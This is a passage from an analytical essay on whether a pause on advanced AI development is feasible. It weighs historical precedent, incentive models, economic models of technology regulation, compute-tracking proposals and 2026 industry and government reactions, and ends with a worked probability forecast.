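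Individual decisions and local conditions also give us good reason to doubt that the course of history is fixed. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be false. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have ended most technological progress. China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed much less there, partly because printers needed thousands of different characters. These examples are weaker evidence that people can choose to avoid a particular technology, since Petrov was not choosing between technologies and people invented movable type in both China and Europe.

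Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that people can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones will probably appear eventually in some form. If he is right, a permanent ban on advanced AI would probably fail, but a pause of several years might succeed.

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that humanity could get better at acting together and could then choose which technologies to develop. This is possible, but a government that has to decide soon can't count on it.

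### When a belief about history affects the outcome

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that forecasts about AI depend heavily on what people believe about history. They divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect artificial general intelligence to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two groups disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technological progress will speed up, continue steadily or stall. Fisher and Severini say that technical knowledge alone can't settle these questions.

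Their examples include mistakes in both directions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended past trends and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a different curve and expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90 per cent. AI has since advanced much further than many sceptics expected. That supports the transformationalists' view of what AI can do, but it doesn't settle whether people could slow it down.

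The belief that AI is inevitable can also help make it so. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and states that believe this have a strong reason to try to develop it first. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that influential people's belief in technology as the driver of history "has real consequences".

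The effect of believing that a pause is impossible depends on the competitors' incentives. Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to pause or continue. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both continue, each gets 2. A company that pauses alone gets 0, and one that continues alone gets 3. If a company thinks the other will pause with probability p, it can expect 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from continuing, so pausing is better only if p is more than two-thirds. With these payoffs, convincing both companies that a pause is impossible is enough to make it fail.

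But if continuing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, a company does better by continuing, whatever it expects the other to do. More optimism about history would not help, and the companies would need an enforceable agreement. Part of the dispute about pausing AI is therefore over which of these situations the companies and governments are in, and we can't learn that from a list of past technologies.

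### What the incentives can prove without the count

Much of the incentive argument holds even if the historical count proves nothing. A government that expects its rivals to gain an advantage from AI has a reason to continue, regardless of what the Ottomans did about printing. Companies have a reason to protect their profits, and people who rely on a technology with no good substitute will resist losing it. Present-day budgets, contracts and sales are evidence of how strong these pressures are.

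The claim that forgone technologies were mostly of low value is plausible but unproven, because nobody has yet collected valuations for a fair sample of candidates. Incentives also do not always favour going ahead. The American government had a selfish reason to restrict CFCs, and a government that feared losing control of an AI system would have a selfish reason to stop its development.

The incentives are also not enough to show that a pause is impossible. They show only that it would be difficult and that somebody would have to pay for it. To conclude that every attempt will fail, Barnett and colleagues need to know that restraint has always failed when the incentives were this strong. That is another claim about all of history, and the cases most likely to be missing from the record are those in which restraint succeeded early.

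## Applying the corrected record to AI

Anyone who forecasts from past cases has to decide which of them AI resembles. Two answers are defensible at the end of 2026, because people already use AI widely and companies are building systems meant to be far more capable.

### Existing AI and the next systems

Survey estimates of the share of firms using AI range from 17 to 88 per cent. Even the lowest is well above the one per cent diffusion that Jovanovic and Rousseau use to mark the start of the electrical era, though they measured diffusion differently.

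Investors are committed too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November in a record-breaking Nasdaq debut, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Karpf (2026) says in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company had been boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. That figure is a sales pitch, but it shows how much investors hope for. Many are also betting on systems that do not exist yet. Peter Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the current wave of data-centre building assumes AI will keep improving.

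The AI that people use today therefore belongs in the same category as electricity and computers. The world has never given up a general-purpose technology already in wide use, and survivorship bias does little to explain why, so the record counts against proposals to withdraw existing AI.

A pause on more capable systems would stop a further stage of AI and leave the present one in use. Nobody has yet seen what that further stage would be used for, so the problem of early stopping returns, and in a worse form. A whole technology that is stopped early may at least get a brief mention in the historical record, but a missing later stage is easy to overlook because the earlier stage is still listed as a success. If governments had frozen computer chips at their 1990 level, economists would still list the computer as a general-purpose technology that spread, and hardly anyone would think to add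 the smartphone to a list of things forgone.

| Reference class | Examples | What the record shows | Distortion by hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies in wide use | Electricity, computers | None given up worldwide without a replacement | Small |
| Young technologies with wide expected uses | Nuclear energy in 1955, molecular manufacturing | A few disputed cases | Large |
| Further stages of technologies in wide use | Supersonic airliners, breeder reactors, new generations of chips | Some stopped, many more went ahead | Large |

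The last row looks the closest to a pause on AI, but its examples of stopping are weak because many people doubted that supersonic airliners or breeder reactors would ever be profitable. A fair count would also have to include every stage that went ahead, such as each new generation of chips, even though nobody remembers these as decisions.

An opponent of a pause has a good objection here, which is that the next AI systems are hardly a young technology. The same companies will build them on the same kind of chips and sell them to the same customers, so the incentives to continue already resemble those of an established industry, even though the historical record about stopping such systems is as poor as it is for a new technology.

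### Pausing electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has compared pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. He was answering people who say they favour technology and economic growth, with AI as the only exception. He argues that simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow about ten times faster or more. AI would then drive most innovation, so the exception would cover nearly everything. Electricity was also one technology among many, but stopping it would have held back most of the others.

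By 1880 people had been sending telegrams across the Atlantic for 14 years. Arc lamps lit some city streets, Thomas Edison had shown his light bulb to the public the previous winter, and Werner von Siemens had run a small electric railway at an exhibition in Berlin. Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, and Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electrical era to 1894. An informed person in 1880 could have expected better lighting, faster messages and perhaps some electric transport, but had little reason to expect refrigerators and none to expect computers.

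The comparison is alarming because of what happened after 1880, so it relies on hindsight. It also depends on choosing a technology that succeeded. Someone in 1955 could have said that pausing nuclear energy would mean doing without nuclear aircraft and whole industrial cities run on reactors. That would have sounded just as alarming, but most of the loss would have been imaginary.

Hindsight does not affect Barnett's growth forecast, however, because he makes it in advance. If the forecast is right, a pause would sacrifice a great deal of economic growth whether or not AI resembles electricity, and people who want one should admit this. The loss would still depend on how long the pause lasted. Stopping work on electricity from 1880 to 1885 would have delayed its benefits by about five years, while abandoning it would have lost them all. The comparison with electricity is about whether a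 pause would be wise, and it doesn't show whether the governments of 1880 could have carried one out.

The most direct reply to Barnett was that electricity never threatened to kill everyone, and that people should accept slower growth in exchange for a notably lower chance of extinction. Another critic disputed how much a pause would slow growth. He expected growth to pass 5 per cent a year even if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, because companies would go on fitting existing AI into robots and other products. He predicted that robots would replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030 even with a pause. Barnett doubted that robots would replace that much labour by then, with or without a pause. He added that most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of AI chips, which companies also need to train robots.

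Barnett had also denied that the danger is new in kind, since farming destroyed the world of the hunter-gatherers and few people now regret it. A critic replied that the first farmers expected bread and did not know that farming would replace whole peoples. Barnett accepted that they knew less than people do now, but still thought it a good trade. Another critic pointed out that most hunter-gatherers never made that trade, because farmers outnumbered them and took their land. That reply weakens Barnett's case that the outcome was acceptable, but it also supports the case that restraint is difficult, since groups that did not farm lost out to groups that did.

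### Two models of when to slow down

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask when a society should slow down a technology that could be useful almost everywhere. They imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

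In their main example, where the two technologies start out equally good, an industry should switch when:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the industry's current gain, which is its output with the new technology (Q_N) minus its output with the old one (Q_O). The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The brackets contain the value of the old technology's lost output plus the lasting net damage, where δ is the damage as a multiple of output. Both continue into the future, so they depend on the discount rate ρ and the growth rates g_O and g_N.

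Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the industries could not switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The discount rate is 4 per cent and the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. With these values, the formula gives the following shares of industries that should have switched.

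| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up, but after the early years it is slower for a technology that improves faster. This surprising result comes from the last term of the formula. Damage grows along with the technology, so when g_N rises from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, a permanent loss rises from the equivalent of 71 years of current damage to 500. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and industries should adopt a faster-improving technology sooner, though still gradually.

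These figures are too fragile to use as a timetable. The model assumes that people learn as much by waiting as by using the technology, which favours delay. It also requires the new technology to improve at a rate below the discount rate, which rules out the tenfold acceleration that Matthew Barnett expects, at least at a discount rate of 4 per cent. In the model, the new technology also keeps improving when nobody uses it, so the results bear on how quickly to adopt AI and much less on whether to stop training better systems.

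*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) deals with some of this in a model where people learn by doing, as a company scales up a technology, and by waiting, as side effects become visible with time. In the model, scaling up cannot be undone. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success.

The policy they study is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale the technology by each date. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The company may not exceed the cap, and it pays nothing while it stays below it.

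Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two results. The first is that the right speed limit gives society the best worst-case outcome, whatever the company knows and however reckless it is, within the limits of the model. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator can do no better than choose the path herself, and the speed limit achieves that. If the company knows more and goes slower than the limit, it has probably seen a reason for caution. Since it is keener to scale up than society is, society gains from that caution too.

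The second result is that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy with the same guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters for feasibility because companies can ignore a limit that they expect the government to drop. But the model has only one company and one regulator, who can enforce the limit. It leaves out rival countries, which are the main reason people give for thinking a pause would fail.

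Both models address whether and how to slow down, and neither predicts that anyone will. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that "perhaps policy action will not materialize even if warranted". They also say that the 2023 letter asking for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. That is a reasonable lesson from the outcome, but it is a poor way to judge the letter, because its signatories could not know how the next three years would go.

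The idea of holding machines back because of what they might become is at least 150 years old. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1872 that he feared "none of the existing machines", only the speed at which they were becoming something else. He went on to argue for destroying the more advanced ones, which goes much further than slowing their development. The passage comes from *Erewhon*, a satirical novel, so it shows that people could imagine restraining machines but not that they could have done it.

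### How long a pause stays possible

Old precedents also don't show how the practical difficulty of a pause changes from year to year. Peter Barnett examines an international agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that undermines the ban, and check one another's compliance. People could keep running existing AI systems.

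The plan depends on training being easier to detect than use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running it takes only a few. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, inspectors would have to watch far smaller groups of machines. Deleting the system would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

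Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 410 in five years, and at the fastest, it would need fewer than 30 in two years.

Barnett sorts the obstacles by how easily governments could reverse them. Progress in training methods and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. The spread of chips and society's dependence on AI are difficult to undo, while AI companies' influence and states' refusal to accept inspections are reversible. He says nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, so governments should start tracking chips and building monitoring tools now, which would cost relatively little and would not commit them to anything.

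Barnett's institute wants the option of a halt, and a warning that time is running out helps its case. But most of his argument rests on technical trends that opponents of a pause would also accept and could use to argue that any ban would soon be evaded. His inspection plan has some precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

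A forecast of whether AI will be paused needs to specify a date. Governments may become more willing to act as the risks become clearer, while their ability to act shrinks. The chance of a pause in a given year could therefore rise for a while and then fall. Counting past technologies would not reveal this pattern.

### The calls for slower development in 2026

What companies and governments did in 2026 is more direct evidence about whether pausing AI is feasible, and survivorship bias in the record of old technologies does not affect it.

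On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of buying time but did not ask anyone to use it yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. One signatory, Laura Weidinger, compared AI to electricity, as Matthew Barnett did, but drew the opposite conclusion. She wrote that if AI will transform the world as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it.

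The heads of the companies followed in September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishing an essay calling for slower development. This went against Peter Barnett's expectation that AI companies would lobby against restraint, though endorsing a slower pace is much easier than adopting one.

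*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", for reasons that don't depend on the history of steam or electricity: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks it can be built safely.

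Anthropic also acted on its own, so a company can evidently delay. The Straits Times reports that the company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used part of the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. It will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build later ones, about a fifth of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei, its chief executive, recommends. The newspaper attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors.

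The opposition is powerful. In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, portrayed the alarm as a political ploy (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. By late October, Washington was losing patience with AI leaders (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*).

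Reports differ on how Amodei's November plan was received. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that his proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. A day later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Both reports can be true if the companies want rules but Congress and the White House do not.

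Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that suit themselves. Karpf wants stronger regulation and thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but also distrusts Amodei's role because Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. If they are right, the companies' appeals are weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, but not necessarily weaker evidence that limits are feasible, since rules that suit powerful companies are easier to pass. CFCs were easier to phase out because some manufacturers could expect to sell the replacements.

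### Combining the count, the incentives and the direct evidence

A forecaster can start with the historical count and adjust the odds for each further piece of evidence. The forecast needs a precise event, for example that before the end of 2030 the United States and China both enforce a limit that stops the training of more capable AI systems for at least six months.

The forecaster starts by giving equal probability to the view that societies never stop such technologies and the view that they stop one in five. The economists' list contains no stopped technologies. If every stopped technology were on record, this would reduce the probability of the second view to 0.5 per cent. If one in ten is on record, the probability is 36 per cent, and if none is, it stays at 50. Multiplying these figures by one in five gives a starting probability for the pause of 0.1, 7 or 10 per cent respectively.

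The other adjustments are invented to show the method. The forecaster divides the odds by three to account for AI's profits and military value. The forecaster then multiplies them by four, because public calls for limits from the leading companies seem four times as likely in a world heading for a pause as in one that is not, and halves them because of the White House's resistance.

| Evidence included | Every stopped technology on record | One in ten on record | None on record |
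|---|---|---|---|
| Historical count | 0.1% | 7% | 10% |
| Plus incentives | 0.03% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Plus the companies' calls | 0.1% | 9% | 13% |
| Plus government resistance | 0.06% | 5% | 7% |

Treating the record as complete makes the pause look almost impossible, whatever the later evidence. After the correction, the forecast depends more on how the forecaster interprets the present than on the remaining uncertainty about the record. The last row rises only from 5 to 7 per cent between the second and third columns. In the second column, a forecaster who thinks the companies' calls are mostly public relations, and multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of four, ends at about 2 per cent, while one who multiplies by ten ends at about 11 per cent.

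The method can easily count the same fact twice. The White House resists limits partly because it fears losing to China, which is already counted among the incentives. A careful forecaster would ask how surprising the resistance is given those incentives, and might then reduce the odds by less than half. The starting figures are also crude. They are too low because they are based on treating a six-month pause as being as hard as forgoing a technology for good, and they are zero if societies have never stopped such a technology.

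Different pauses also need separate forecasts. A company has already delayed its own training for a few weeks. An American law imposing a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would need the support of Congress and the president, so that forecast should depend mostly on politics in Washington. An international halt lasting years would need inspections that both the United States and China accept. The state of chip tracking and of relations between the two countries is better evidence of whether that could happen than the history of electricity.
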